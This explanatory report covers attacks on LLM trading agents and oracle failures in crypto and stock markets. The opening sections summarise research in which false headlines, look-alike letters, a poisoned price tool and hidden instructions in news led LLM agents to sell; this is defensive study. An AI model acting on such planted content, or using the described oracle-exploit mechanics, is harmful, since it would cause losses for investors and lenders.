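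The way researchers present false news can also make test results misleading. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena first put the fabricated item in a block labeled as adversarial, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision. When they placed the same item among the ordinary headlines, the model changed its decision 46% of the time. Three other models, from OpenAI and Google, changed theirs in 60% to 72% of these trials.

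More capable models gave mixed results in that study. The five strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. GPT-5 resisted false reports of wrongdoing better than GPT-4o did, but it was worse at resisting false technical indicators. The tests covered only five shares, so the pattern could change with more data.

None of these experiments includes results for the GPT-6 models of late 2026, although TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, already used GPT-6 Sol by default in its released code. The newest models might do better, but the results so far give little reason to assume so, since models from several companies acted on false information and the newer ones did not consistently resist it.

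### Several agents in one pipeline

Many designs divide the work among several LLM agents. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied a pipeline with an analyst, a researcher, a trader and a risk manager. One attacker could only plant content on websites that the analyst used, while the other could tamper with the instructions of an agent inside the pipeline, which takes much more access. They tried four ways of connecting the agents and, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes*, concluded that none was inherently robust.

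Wang and Saxena compared three arrangements with a single agent, using the same false news and eight shares.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed by false news |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk evaluator, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts who report to an aggregator, then trader | 9% |
| Three analysts who debate for two rounds, then trader | 74% |

Debate failed because the analyst agents repeated the false claim to one another until the repetition looked like agreement. A program that counts news outlets makes the same mistake when several outlets have copied one report. The aggregator instead compared the claim with the other analysts' assessments and gave the trader a hedged summary. The false claim still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, but the trader rarely acted on it.

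The 9% figure is the lowest for any arrangement, but it may not reflect better judgement. All three analysts used the same news feed, so none could independently check whether the report was true. A pipeline that ignores 91% of false breaking news might also ignore most true breaking news. The researchers reported almost no false alarms, but they measured these on ordinary news, where the agent would have traded only one of the eight shares anyway. A fair test would include true reports as sudden and important as the false ones.

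A risk manager can even make things worse if it treats selling as the cautious choice, because it will then support selling on false bad news. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the same researchers gave two models a prompt that imitated a team, with summaries from analysts and a risk manager who urged the trader to protect capital. DeepSeek still sold on false news in at least 25 of 27 cases for each headline, and Luna in at least 20. The test used a single prompt, not a real pipeline.

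### How well the defences work

Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that changed the look-alike letters in their attack back to ordinary ones. It worked every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. An attacker could choose other symbols, and some of those have ordinary uses, so a filter that replaced them all would damage genuine headlines. Filtering also doesn't stop false reports written in ordinary text. Even so, it is a quick protection that many systems seem to lack. Of four common software libraries for collecting web pages, only one removed hidden text and none standardised unusual letters by default.

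A second source is useful only if it is independent of the first. The four hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so checking the sender's name would probably not have caught any of them. Tools also need checking. The false price tool in *TradeTrap* worked normally until a chosen date, so a test before then would have found nothing wrong. Yan and colleagues recommend verifying account records and checking that an agent's components agree, but they did not measure how much this helps.

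Comparing news with prices works when false information contradicts numbers that the agent already has. In one small test, GPT-4o rejected every false panel of technical indicators, probably because it also had the real indicators. It still acted on 93% of the false reports of wrongdoing, which prices could not disprove. Waiting for prices to confirm a report also reduces profit when the report is true, and prices can seem to confirm a false report, as they did when the market rose after the false tariff report of April 2025.

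Wang and Saxena tested limits imposed outside the language model in a simulated market with one stock worth $100 a share. Some traders always bought when the price fell below that value. Another 400 agents each held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes, and bought or sold as often as the real models had in the earlier tests. The researchers then added three controls. An emergency halt froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after a sudden fall, without waiting for a language model to respond. A loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position, and a cap kept it from holding more than 300 shares. A source check made agents ignore headlines that lacked a second source.

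The table shows the deepest average price fall for agents that behaved like DeepSeek. The "large sale" is an ordinary sell order with no false news.

| Control | False headline | Large sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Emergency halt | 1.1% | 2.6% |

The source check completely removed the effect of the false headline, but this was guaranteed because the researchers gave the headline no second source. The check did not help against the large sale, where the agents were reacting to the price. The halt helped in both cases because it did not depend on why the price was falling. It also stopped trading when nothing was wrong, on average 0.6 times per calm hour for DeepSeek's agents and 2.4 times for Gemini's. A less sensitive trigger reduced these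 rates to 0.2 and 1.5.

The action a loss limit triggers is just as important. If the limit sold an agent's shares instead of stopping the agent from trading, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each round of forced sales pushed other agents over their own limits, which is the positive feedback that stop orders can cause in real markets.

These results favour waiting more than a real market might. The simulated share has a known value and traders are always ready to buy below it, so a price that falls too far will recover. The agents also all had a four-minute decision cycle. When the cycle varied between one and ten minutes, the proportion of false-headline runs that ended in a crash dropped from 100% to 13%. In a test with true bad news, agents without controls did worse than investors who held their shares, because so many sales at once pushed the price below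 the share's new value. A single small agent that sold before everyone else could still have gained.

Position limits are useful even for a single agent, and they work whether or not anyone detects the attack. The fixed-sequence agent in *TradeTrap* built up bets that averaged more than six times the value of its portfolio. A limit based on the broker's real records would have stopped it long before that. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a successful false report led the agent to trade about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power. A cap of 5% of buying power per news item would have limited that trade to $1,000, but it would also make the agent's trades on true news much smaller.

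Few published LLM trading systems enforce loss or position limits outside the model. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven and found none that did. These were research prototypes that could not place real orders, so anyone who connected one to a brokerage account would have to add the limits. The law already requires some of these limits for conventional automated trading.

Two of those seven systems ran model-written code on the operator's own computer without isolating it. In such a system, instructions hidden in a news item could end up as a running program. Operators can close that route by keeping the model that processes outside text separate from anything that can run code or place orders.

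Having a language model rate the news while a fixed formula does the trading does not stop false information from affecting trades. The program that Rizvani and colleagues attacked worked this way, with the model supplying only a company name and a rating, yet its returns changed by several points after one day's input was altered. The seven-day average cut the effect of that day's rating to a seventh, but the small change in the score was still enough to cross the buying threshold, at which point the program took a full-sized position. Making the position grow gradually with the score would reduce that effect, but it would also make positions smaller when the signal is correct but weak.

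## The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges and lending services let customers borrow against the tokens they own. If those tokens lose too much value, a program sells them to repay the loan without asking the borrower. This is called a liquidation. The program doesn't use news or forecasts. It values the tokens at the price given by a source called a price oracle, which may be one exchange's latest trade, an average across several exchanges or a fixed number.

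Suppose a borrower pledges 1,000 tokens that normally trade at $1 and borrows $800. The lender lets the debt reach 90% of the collateral's value. In *When the Peg Breaks* (Li and Xu, 2026), liquidation begins when the oracle price drops below *D* / (*λQ*), where *D* is the debt, *Q* is the number of tokens and *λ* is the limit. Here that is 800 / (0.9 × 1,000), or about $0.89. Selling the tokens at that price would still cover the debt, but selling them at $0.75 would leave the lender $50 short, so there is good reason for the program to act quickly.

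Traders who borrow to make bigger bets are much closer to the threshold. In *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*, White gives the example of a trader who puts up $10,000, borrows $90,000 and buys bitcoin. A fall of less than 2% is enough for the exchange to sell the whole position.

### From a tariff threat to $19 billion of forced sales

At 4:50 pm New York time (20:50 UTC) on Friday 10 October, President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on China by 100%. US stock exchanges had closed for the weekend, but crypto trades around the clock. Bitcoin lost more than $10,000 within minutes. Forced sales pushed prices lower and triggered more forced sales, while market makers pulled their orders.

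Exchanges liquidated about $19.3 billion of positions held by nearly 1.7 million traders in 24 hours, according to data cited in CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash*. This was a record total for the size of the positions, but traders lost less than that because much of the money was borrowed. Outsiders can't check the total closely. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance, the largest crypto exchange, no longer publishes its record of individual liquidations, so researchers have to infer them from other trading data.

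A forced sale into a thin order book can raise less than the trader owes. Exchanges cover the gap from an insurance fund, and White reports that Binance's fund shrank by about $188 million that day. If the fund isn't enough, an exchange can close the profitable positions of customers who had bet on the fall. This is called auto-deleveraging, and *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes 10–11 October as its largest use so far. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports $2.05 billion of these closures on the futures exchange Hyperliquid. Auto-deleveraging keeps the exchange solvent, but a customer who owned bitcoin and had sold futures as protection could lose that protection in the middle of the crash.

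*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) found, from a log of individual trades, that each liquidation triggered fewer than one more on average. Such a chain is called subcritical, and it dies out unless something else keeps pushing prices down. The log began only in May 2025, so the finding is based on this one crash.

Much of bitcoin's fall lasted, although White calls the episode a flash crash. Bitcoin dropped to about 15% below its morning price and was still 13% below it when White wrote, so only about an eighth of the fall had reversed. Later news may have affected that figure. The prices of three tokens on Binance moved quite differently.

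### The fall of USDe on Binance

Ethena Labs designed its token USDe to trade at $1, but it fell to $0.65 on Binance. Two other tokens, WBETH and BNSOL, represent ether and solana that their owners have locked up to earn rewards, and each should be worth at least one unit of the underlying coin. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* recorded a low of $430.65 for WBETH, though ether never fell below $3,435 in the crash. BNSOL fell to $34.90, while solana's low was $168.79. None of the three tokens fell nearly as far on other exchanges.

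The table combines White's time for the tariff post with the times in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* and in Binance's statements, including a later report summarised by MEXC, another crypto exchange.

| UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | Trump posts the tariff threat |
| 21:16–21:21 | Hyperliquid closes profitable positions |
| 21:18–21:51 | Transfers between customers' Binance accounts slow down |
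| 21:20–21:21 | Prices across the market reach their low |
| 21:36–22:15 | Binance's price indexes for USDe, WBETH and BNSOL go wrong |

Arbitrageurs would normally have closed such a gap by buying USDe on Binance and selling it elsewhere. Guy Young, Ethena's founder, said that trouble with deposits and withdrawals had stopped market makers from doing this on Binance (australianews, 2025), and that Ethena was still redeeming the tokens. Young had an interest in blaming Binance, but the small price falls elsewhere support his account.

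The local price mattered so much because Binance also used it to value collateral. According to a notice from Binance (2025), its WBETH index had been weighted 20% to the token's dollar price on Binance and 80% to its price in ether on Binance, converted into dollars. Both prices depended on there being buyers on the same exchange.

As a simplified example, suppose that every 10 million USDe sold on an exchange lowers its price there by five cents. Five groups of borrowers have each pledged 10 million USDe as collateral, with liquidation prices of 92, 87, 82, 77 and 72 cents. Frightened holders sell 20 million, and the price drops from $1 to 90 cents. The exchange then liquidates the group at 92, which lowers the price to 85 and triggers the liquidation at 87. This continues until all five groups have lost their collateral and the price is 65 cents. The forced sales total 50 million, two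 and a half times the initial sale.

Now suppose the exchange's own price makes up only a fifth of the index, and the rest comes from larger markets where USDe is still at $1. When the local price falls to 90 cents, the index falls only to 98 cents, so the exchange liquidates nobody and the local price stops falling. The holders who sold still lose about five cents a token on average, but the borrowers lose nothing.

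A related problem affected tokens such as ATOM. It reportedly traded below one cent on Binance before returning to about $3.50 (The Block, *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses*, 2025). Binance explained that sell orders had used up the recent bids and reached old ones, some of which customers had left open since 2019. These bids were genuine, unlike the stub quotes of May 2010, but they were no better as a measure of value.

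### Binance's explanation and the suspicion of an attack

Binance denied that the three tokens had caused the crash. Its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* put the market's low at 21:20–21:21 and the tokens' severe falls after 21:36. The Hyperliquid data fit the time given for the low. According to Binance's later report, about 75% of the day's liquidations had already happened by 21:36.

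This is good evidence that the tokens didn't start the crash, but it doesn't show that they were harmless. If the percentage applies to the whole market, the later quarter of liquidations would total nearly $5 billion, although some of those would have happened anyway. In the same report, Binance accepted that its indexes had relied too heavily on its own order books.

Binance paid about $283 million to customers who had lost collateral or were harmed by failed transfers. CoinGape reported that borrowers would receive the difference between their liquidation price and the market price at midnight UTC. Two days later Binance offered another $300 million to liquidated customers and $100 million in low-interest loans to institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). Binance also added redemption values to the indexes and set a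 soft minimum price in the USDe index.

Binance had announced part of the fix before the crash, which fed the suspicion that someone had attacked the exchange. On 6 October it said it would start valuing WBETH and BNSOL by what holders could redeem them for, and after the crash it brought the change forward to 11 October. For the four days before the crash, anyone could read that the old method depended on Binance's own prices and would soon be replaced. An attacker could have sold the tokens to set off liquidations and profited from a bet on falling prices.

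But the notice did not cover USDe, which also fell, and the collapse came a quarter of an hour after the market's low. An opportunist might have waited for such a moment, but ordinary panic and broken transfers would produce the same timing. Blockworks' *Attack on Binance?* called the episode an unsolved mystery. The public evidence can't show who sold first or whether the same people gained from the fall, though Binance's account records could.

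1Token guessed instead that the trouble began with one very large trader's liquidation or with repeated borrowing against USDe. A holder can pledge USDe as collateral, borrow dollars, buy more USDe and pledge that as well. If each loan is 80% of the collateral's value, $100 can grow into almost $500 of USDe, and a lender may have to sell nearly all of it at once.

In January 2026 Star Xu, head of the rival exchange OKX, blamed the crash on "irresponsible marketing campaigns by certain companies", which CoinGecko interprets as a reference to Binance. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusations against Binance "far-fetched" in Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). Xu's complaint is about the risks customers had been encouraged to take, and it would still apply even if nobody attacked the oracle.

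There is a separate suspicion of insider trading. White describes a trader on Hyperliquid who bet heavily against bitcoin and ether before the tariff post and made more than $150 million. Even if the trader knew about the tariffs in advance, that would not show that anyone had tampered with the price of USDe.

### Mango Markets: raising the price on purpose

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg openly exploited an oracle in the opposite direction, by pushing a price up. Mango Markets was a decentralised finance (DeFi) platform, run by code on a blockchain, where customers could trade and borrow against their trading gains. Eisenberg took a large futures position that would gain if the platform's token, MNGO, rose, and then bought MNGO on other platforms. The oracle picked up the higher price, the position showed a huge profit, and Eisenberg withdrew about $110 million of other customers' crypto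 against it.

Borrowers on Binance lost their collateral because it was priced too low. On Mango, the lenders took the loss, because a price that was too high let a borrower take out far more than the collateral was worth. A check that only slows down liquidations would not have protected those lenders.

Prosecutors charged Eisenberg in January 2023, and a jury convicted him in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions on 23 May 2025. Bloomberg's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show any false statement to Mango. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought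 those charges in the wrong district, leaving a new prosecution possible.

The ruling did not make it legal to manipulate an oracle. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) interprets the ruling to mean that a platform's code can define what its users may expect of one another on that platform. The court judged the MNGO trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market. Still, a lender that relies on prosecution for protection takes a considerable risk, and using a better oracle is cheaper.

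### Averaging the price over time

The most common remedy is a time-averaged price. Suppose a token has traded at $1.00 and drops to $0.65. After *m* minutes at the lower price, a 30-minute average reads

1.00 − 0.35 × *m* / 30, for *m* up to 30.

| Minutes at $0.65 | 5-minute average | 30-minute average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.988 |
| 5 | 0.650 | 0.942 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.883 |
| 20 | 0.650 | 0.767 |
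| 30 | 0.650 | 0.650 |

After one minute the 30-minute average is about $0.988, far above the borrower's liquidation price of $0.89, so the borrower keeps the tokens if the price then recovers. If the fall is real, the lender can't act for about nine and a half minutes, until the average reaches $0.89. By then the collateral is worth $650 and the debt is still $800.

The delay also lets people profit from new loans. With the token at $0.65 and the average at $0.88, someone can buy a token, pledge it as collateral, borrow 90% of $0.88 and never repay. They gain about 14 cents a token before fees, at the lender's expense. The trade stays profitable for nearly 24 minutes after the fall, until 90% of the average drops below $0.65.

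A lender can protect itself by lending less. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) argues that time-averaged oracles usually need stricter loan limits because they lag. To be safe against this fall, the lender would have had to lend at most 65 cents per token instead of 80. Every borrower would then have been able to borrow less against the same collateral, even on ordinary days.

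Averages work best against very short manipulation. A blockchain processes trades in batches called blocks. If a trader pushes the price from $1.00 to $0.65 for a single 12-second block, the 30-minute average falls by only about a quarter of a cent. Upward manipulation is more dangerous, because a price can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. One block at $100 would lift the average from $1.00 to $1.66. A lender could instead use the median price over the past 30 minutes, which one extreme price barely affects, but the median would take about 15 minutes to register a real fall.

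A 30-minute average would probably have prevented some of the liquidations on Binance, since USDe was at its lowest only briefly. But it would not have fully solved the problem, because Binance's indexes were wrong for about 40 minutes, and by the end the average would have contained only bad prices.

### Other exchanges, redemption values and speed limits

The other checks are easiest to compare after the same ten minutes in two cases. In the first column, the token has dropped to $0.65 on a single exchange because buyers are missing there, and a perfect oracle would report $1.00. In the second, the token is worth only $0.65 and every exchange shows that price, so a perfect oracle would report $0.65.

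| Price the lender uses | Buyers missing on one exchange | Real loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| Latest price on that exchange | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Its 30-minute average | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Its price, allowed to move one cent a minute | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Median of five exchanges | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Official redemption value | 1.00 | 1.00 until the issuer cuts it |

The average and the limit on price changes give the same reading in both cases because they only slow the changes in a single price. Only the median gets both cases right, because it takes into account whether prices in the rest of the market match.

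An attacker can still defeat a median by moving the price on three of the five exchanges. That would be very expensive for bitcoin but fairly cheap for a token like MNGO, which few people trade on any exchange. A median can also fail by accident. White reports that several exchanges besides Binance had outages, delayed trades or inaccurate prices on 10 October. If three of the five feeds freeze at $1.00 while the price really is falling, the median stays at $1.00. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) argues that such errors are most likely in a crisis, when manipulation is most profitable and congested networks delay updates.

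Separate operators of a price feed may rely on the same data sources. The feed behind Chainlink's *USDe / USD* price page collects answers from many separate operators and has an update threshold of 0.5%. Having many operators protects against a dishonest or broken one, but it would protect much less against a bad price on an exchange if most of them took their data from there.

There is also a reasonable argument for valuing USDe at the exchange's own price. When withdrawals fail, an exchange that has to sell USDe can only sell it to its own customers, who were then paying $0.65. Valuing it at $1.00 is a bet that withdrawals will resume before the borrower's other losses grow. That bet would have succeeded within the hour on 10 October, but it would have been a bad one if Ethena had stopped redemptions.

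21Shares' *Why did Ethena’s stablecoin remain stable onchain but depegged on Binance?* recommends averaging prices over both time and venues. This is harder to manipulate, but it reacts more slowly than the median alone. In a real fall, a 30-minute average of the median would be $0.88 after ten minutes, the same as the average from one exchange. The combination makes sense for tokens that trade thinly everywhere, because an attacker might briefly control most of their prices. For a widely traded token, the harm from the extra delay probably outweighs the added protection.

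A limit on how fast the oracle's price can change has a similar weakness. The limit is public, so if it were one cent a minute, an informed trader would know how long the lender would overvalue a collapsing token. A hard floor is worse, because if the oracle never went below $0.90, a lender with a 90% loan-to-value limit would keep lending 81 cents against a token worth almost nothing.

### When the official value was wrong

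Binance's switch to redemption values fixed the problem of October 2025, but many DeFi lending platforms already ignored market prices and valued certain tokens at their official value. Li and Xu studied 15 cases between August 2023 and August 2026 in which such a token fell and platforms kept valuing it above its market price. Losses totaled $686.8 million, and 66% of that fell on lenders who had never owned the token.

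The mechanism is the unpaid loan described above, but without a time limit. Suppose a token falls to $0.50 while the lender still values it at $1.00. A trader buys the token for $0.50, borrows $0.90 against it and never repays the loan, making $0.40. The lender keeps a token worth $0.50 and loses $0.40, or 44% of the loan.

In March 2026 someone used a stolen key to create unbacked units of a dollar token called USR. Lenders kept valuing USR at $1.00, and people borrowed $9.07 million against it. Li and Xu found that these loans came after the market price had dropped far enough to make borrowing profitable, as their model predicts. In June another dollar token, msUSD, fell to $0.157 after the firm that vouched for its reserves stopped doing so. Lenders lost $17.5 million.

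An oracle that follows the market price can also harm borrowers. In March 2023 the dollar token USDC fell to about $0.88, and so did its price on the oracle used by Aave, a large DeFi lender. Aave was left with only about $300,000 of unpaid debt, but borrowers lost collateral at the depressed price before USDC returned to $1.00.

A lender could value collateral at the lower of its market price and redemption value when making new loans, and use a slower or broader price for liquidations. New borrowers could then not exploit a collapsed token, and existing borrowers would not lose their collateral to a brief dip. If the fall turned out to be real, the lender would still hold its existing loans against the fallen token. During a false alarm, honest customers could borrow less.

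No price rule would have stopped the largest 2026 loss that Li and Xu studied. In April a forged message released 116,500 units of rsETH, a token tied to ether. The attacker pledged them as collateral before the market price moved, so the loans would have been approved under any oracle that followed the market, and borrowers took $194.9 million. Aave's cap on rsETH deposits stopped the outflow within minutes of being reached. Such a cap doesn't depend on having the right price, though it also turns away honest customers once it is full.

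At the end of October 2026, thieves hacked Binance. dpa-AFX's *$6.3 Billion Binance Hack Shocks Crypto Markets* (2026) called it the largest crypto hack ever. Bitcoin slid below $78,000, and exchanges liquidated nearly $1 billion of derivatives, according to Halvorsen (2026), in *Nearly $1B Liquidated as Bitcoin Slides Below $78,000*. That is about a twentieth of the total for 10 October 2025. Real bad news was behind this fall, so an oracle that ignored the lower prices would have left lenders exposed.

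## Two market falls compared: August 2024 and June 2026

Forced sales by people trading with borrowed money also deepened the fall of Monday 5 August 2024, when the TOPIX, a broad index of Japanese shares, lost 12% in a day. Japanese shares regained much of that loss on the Tuesday and most of it by the Friday. The KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, lost 9.99% on 23 June 2026. In early December 2026, it was still more than 40% below its June peak.

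### The yen trades behind August 2024

A study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, traced much of the selling in August 2024 to carry trades (Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, 2024, *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*). In a carry trade, an investor borrows in a currency with low interest rates, such as the yen, and invests in one with higher rates.

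Suppose a fund has $1 million of its own, borrows yen worth $9 million at 0.5% a year and buys $10 million of dollar bonds that pay 5%. If the exchange rate doesn't change, it earns $455,000 a year, about 45% on its own money. If the yen rises by 5%, the debt grows by $450,000 in dollar terms, almost a year's income. If the lender requires the fund's own money to cover at least a tenth of its assets, the remaining $550,000 supports only $5.5 million of bonds. The fund has to sell the other $4.5 million and buy yen to repay part of the loan. That pushes the yen up further and puts other funds that borrowed yen in the same position.

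Modest news started the selling. The Bank of Japan had just raised interest rates, and a somewhat disappointing US jobs report came out on Friday 2 August. Aquilina and colleagues argue that the report was hardly clear evidence of a worsening economy, let alone a recession. But many positions depended on calm markets, and August trading is thin.

Safeguards added to the pressure to sell. Japan's securities clearing house, which guarantees trades and collects deposits against losses, required 60–80% larger deposits on bets that share indexes would rise. This protected the clearing house, but traders who couldn't find the extra cash had to sell. Bitcoin and ether lost up to 20%, which suggests some people were selling unrelated assets to raise money.

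A program could not easily have measured the danger beforehand. The BIS study's rough estimate of yen-funded positions is ¥40 trillion ($250 billion), which is probably too low. The most up-to-date figure, for speculators' futures bets against the yen, was only about ¥2 trillion.

### Why the VIX jumped before US shares opened

The VIX is an index of how much traders expect the S&P 500 to move over the next month, calculated from option prices. Risk managers and trading programs use it as an input. Before the US stock market opened on 5 August 2024, the VIX rose 180% to almost 66, a level it had reached only in 2008 and March 2020. It finished the day around 39. Todorov and Vilkov (2024), in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, found that a large part of the jump probably came from how the index handles thinly traded options.

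A put option pays out if the S&P 500 falls below a set level, called the strike price. A put with a strike far below the current index works like insurance against a crash, and it is normally cheap. Leaving out interest and a small correction, the formula is

VIX ≈ 100 × √[ (2/*T*) × Σ (Δ*K* / *K*²) × *Q*(*K*) ].

The sum runs over options with different strikes *K*. Δ*K* is the gap between neighbouring strikes, and *T* is the time until the options expire, in years. *Q*(*K*) is the midpoint between the option's best bid and best ask, so the VIX can rise without any trades. Dividing by *K*² gives low strikes extra weight, so an option with a strike at 80% of the index counts 1.56 times as much as an equally priced one at 100%.

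Todorov and Vilkov use the example of a put with a bid of 5 cents and an ask of 15, and so a midpoint of 10. If both prices rise by 5 cents, the midpoint becomes 15. But a market maker who fears a rush of buyers might raise the bid to 10 and the ask to 30, which makes the midpoint 20. If every option in the formula changed in this second way, the VIX would rise by 41% instead of 22%, although the bids would be the same in both cases.

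The quotes that morning fit this explanation. For some puts with very low strikes, the gap between bid and ask exceeded 80% of the midpoint, compared with about 25% on other days. Market makers had sold many puts over the previous sessions and were wary of selling more. Puts with strikes below the current index accounted for about 86% of the spike, but that cannot all be attributed to wide quotes, because such puts also become more valuable when investors have good reason to fear a fall.

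Bloomberg's *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Spike Isn't That Surprising in Panicked Market* (2024) reports that Cboe, which owns the VIX, accepted that thin trading played a role in the surge but thought growing fear of contagion justified it. Cboe has an interest in defending its index, but it was partly right, because the VIX was still far above its starting level of about 23.5 at the close, when the options market was busy again.

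A program could have compared the VIX with other measures of volatility. The volatility implied by options with strikes near the current index level rose much less, and so did VIX futures, which are contracts on the future level of the VIX. The gap between the VIX and the nearest futures contract was the largest on record. Futures often lag the VIX in a real crisis too, because traders expect volatility to fall, so a program that required the two to match would sometimes react too late. Checking the width of the option quotes is a more direct test, but it requires data on hundreds of options instead of one number.

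### How a volatility reading turns into sales

Some funds try to keep the volatility of their portfolio constant by holding fewer shares when markets become more volatile. Their rule is

share holding = fund's capital × target volatility / measured volatility.

The table is for a fund with $100 million, a volatility target of 12% and the VIX as its measure of volatility. It excludes changes in the value of the shares themselves.

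| VIX reading | Share holding | Sale needed |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5, before the jump | $51 million | none |
| 66, at the peak | $18 million | $33 million |
| 39, at the close | $31 million | $20 million |

A fund that acted on the peak would have sold $33 million of shares, then bought back about $13 million by the close. A fund that recalculated only after each day's close would have avoided the unnecessary trades but held more shares through the day's fall.

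Many such funds measure volatility from past price moves instead, which avoids the problem with option quotes but creates another. Suppose a Japanese share index has moved 1% a day, and a fund uses the last 20 days. After a 12% fall, the typical daily move becomes √[(19 × 1² + 12²) / 20], or 2.85%, so the fund sells 65% of its shares. If the index rises by 10% the next day, the rise also counts as volatility. The measure climbs to 3.62%, and the fund cuts its holding to 28% of the original level just as prices recover. The holding stays nearly that low until the two days drop out of the calculation a month later.

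With a 60-day window, the first sale would be 46% of the holding instead of 65%. The longer window helps after a brief shock, but it leaves the fund with too many shares if volatility stays high.

The VIX spike can't have caused the fall in Japan, because Tokyo had already closed before US pre-market trading began. It could only have added to selling later in the day in Europe and the United States, where losses were much smaller. Neither BIS study measured how much volatility-targeting funds sold. Todorov and Vilkov found that option market makers probably had to hedge by buying as the S&P 500 fell, which would have softened the fall.

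### What happened in South Korea

The KOSPI closed at a record 9,114.55 on 22 June 2026. The next day it opened slightly lower and fell through the session. After the index had been down more than 8% for a minute, the Korea Exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes at about 2:33 pm, according to *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%* (Jun, 2026). The index closed at 8,203.84. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the two memory-chip makers that dominate it, each lost more than 12%.

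Foreign investors sold a net 5.79 trillion won ($3.8 billion), while individual Koreans bought a record net 11.11 trillion won. The next day, Morgan Stanley's Korea strategist wrote that the plunge was probably not the start of a bear market and gave 6,500 as the pessimistic case for the index (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI rebounds from sharp sell-off on Samsung buyback hopes*).

The individual buyers and Morgan Stanley seemed right for two days. Hopes that Samsung would buy back shares lifted the KOSPI on Wednesday. On Thursday strong results from Micron, a US memory-chip maker, took it to 8,930.30, according to a report by the Chinese financial site 中财网, *韩国股市收盘大涨逾5%，盘中一度收复9000点关口* (2026). By then the index had recovered 80% of Tuesday's fall. On Friday it dropped 5.81% and the exchange halted trading again, according to Jun's *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips* (2026).

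On 21 July, the index was 25.96% below its peak, according to 虎嗅网's *跌停潮之后* (2026), which the Chinese business site republished from the *Economic Observer*. That is consistent with the close of 6,856.83 a week earlier, reported in Lee's *KOSPI closes higher after wild swing, Kosdaq hits year low* (2026). The later levels in the table come from Lee's *'Black Tuesday'* (2026), Park's *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff concerns weigh* (2026), and The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026).

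| Date in 2026 | KOSPI close | Below the 22 June peak |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June | 8,203.84 | 10.0% |
| 25 June | 8,930.30 | 2.0% |
| 26 June | 8,411.21 | 7.7% |
| 14 July | 6,856.83 | 24.8% |
| 28 July | 6,023.63 | 33.9% |
| 25 November | 4,697.51 | 48.5% |
| 4 December | 5,241.55 | 42.5% |

The index also recovered towards 7,000 by the start of October, according to International Business Times' *KOSPI Jumps Nearly 2% Toward 7,000 as Micron Blowout Revives Samsung* (2026), but it lost those gains too. Someone who bought at the close on 23 June was up 9% two days later and down 36% on 4 December. Before this decline, the KOSPI had more than doubled between the start of the year and its peak.

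### Why chip shares kept falling

Technology companies had been spending heavily on AI data centres, which need large amounts of memory, but investors began to doubt that the spending would continue. On 2 July Meta announced plans to rent out unused computing power, and many took this as a sign that the building boom had peaked. Micron's shares fell more than 10% that day. On 13 July a Korean broker forecast that SK hynix's quarterly operating profit would be 60.4 trillion won, more than six times the figure of a year earlier but below the 65 trillion that analysts expected. Later that month CXMT, a Chinese rival in memory chips, made a strong stock market debut in Shanghai, and the KOSPI fell 10.84% the next day.

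South Korea's exports in November were twice those of a year earlier, with chips leading the growth, according to Lee (2026) in *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*. Shares could fall despite strong current business because a share's price depends on many years of profits. Suppose investors value a company at the sum of ten years' profits of 10 each, or 100. If they come to believe that profits will halve from the third year, the value drops to 60 while this year's profit is unchanged. Investment banks gave a similar reason in November for lowering their price targets for both companies, saying that more supply and slower demand could push memory prices down by 2028. On 4 December the KOSPI lost 5% after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was falling short of its internal target.

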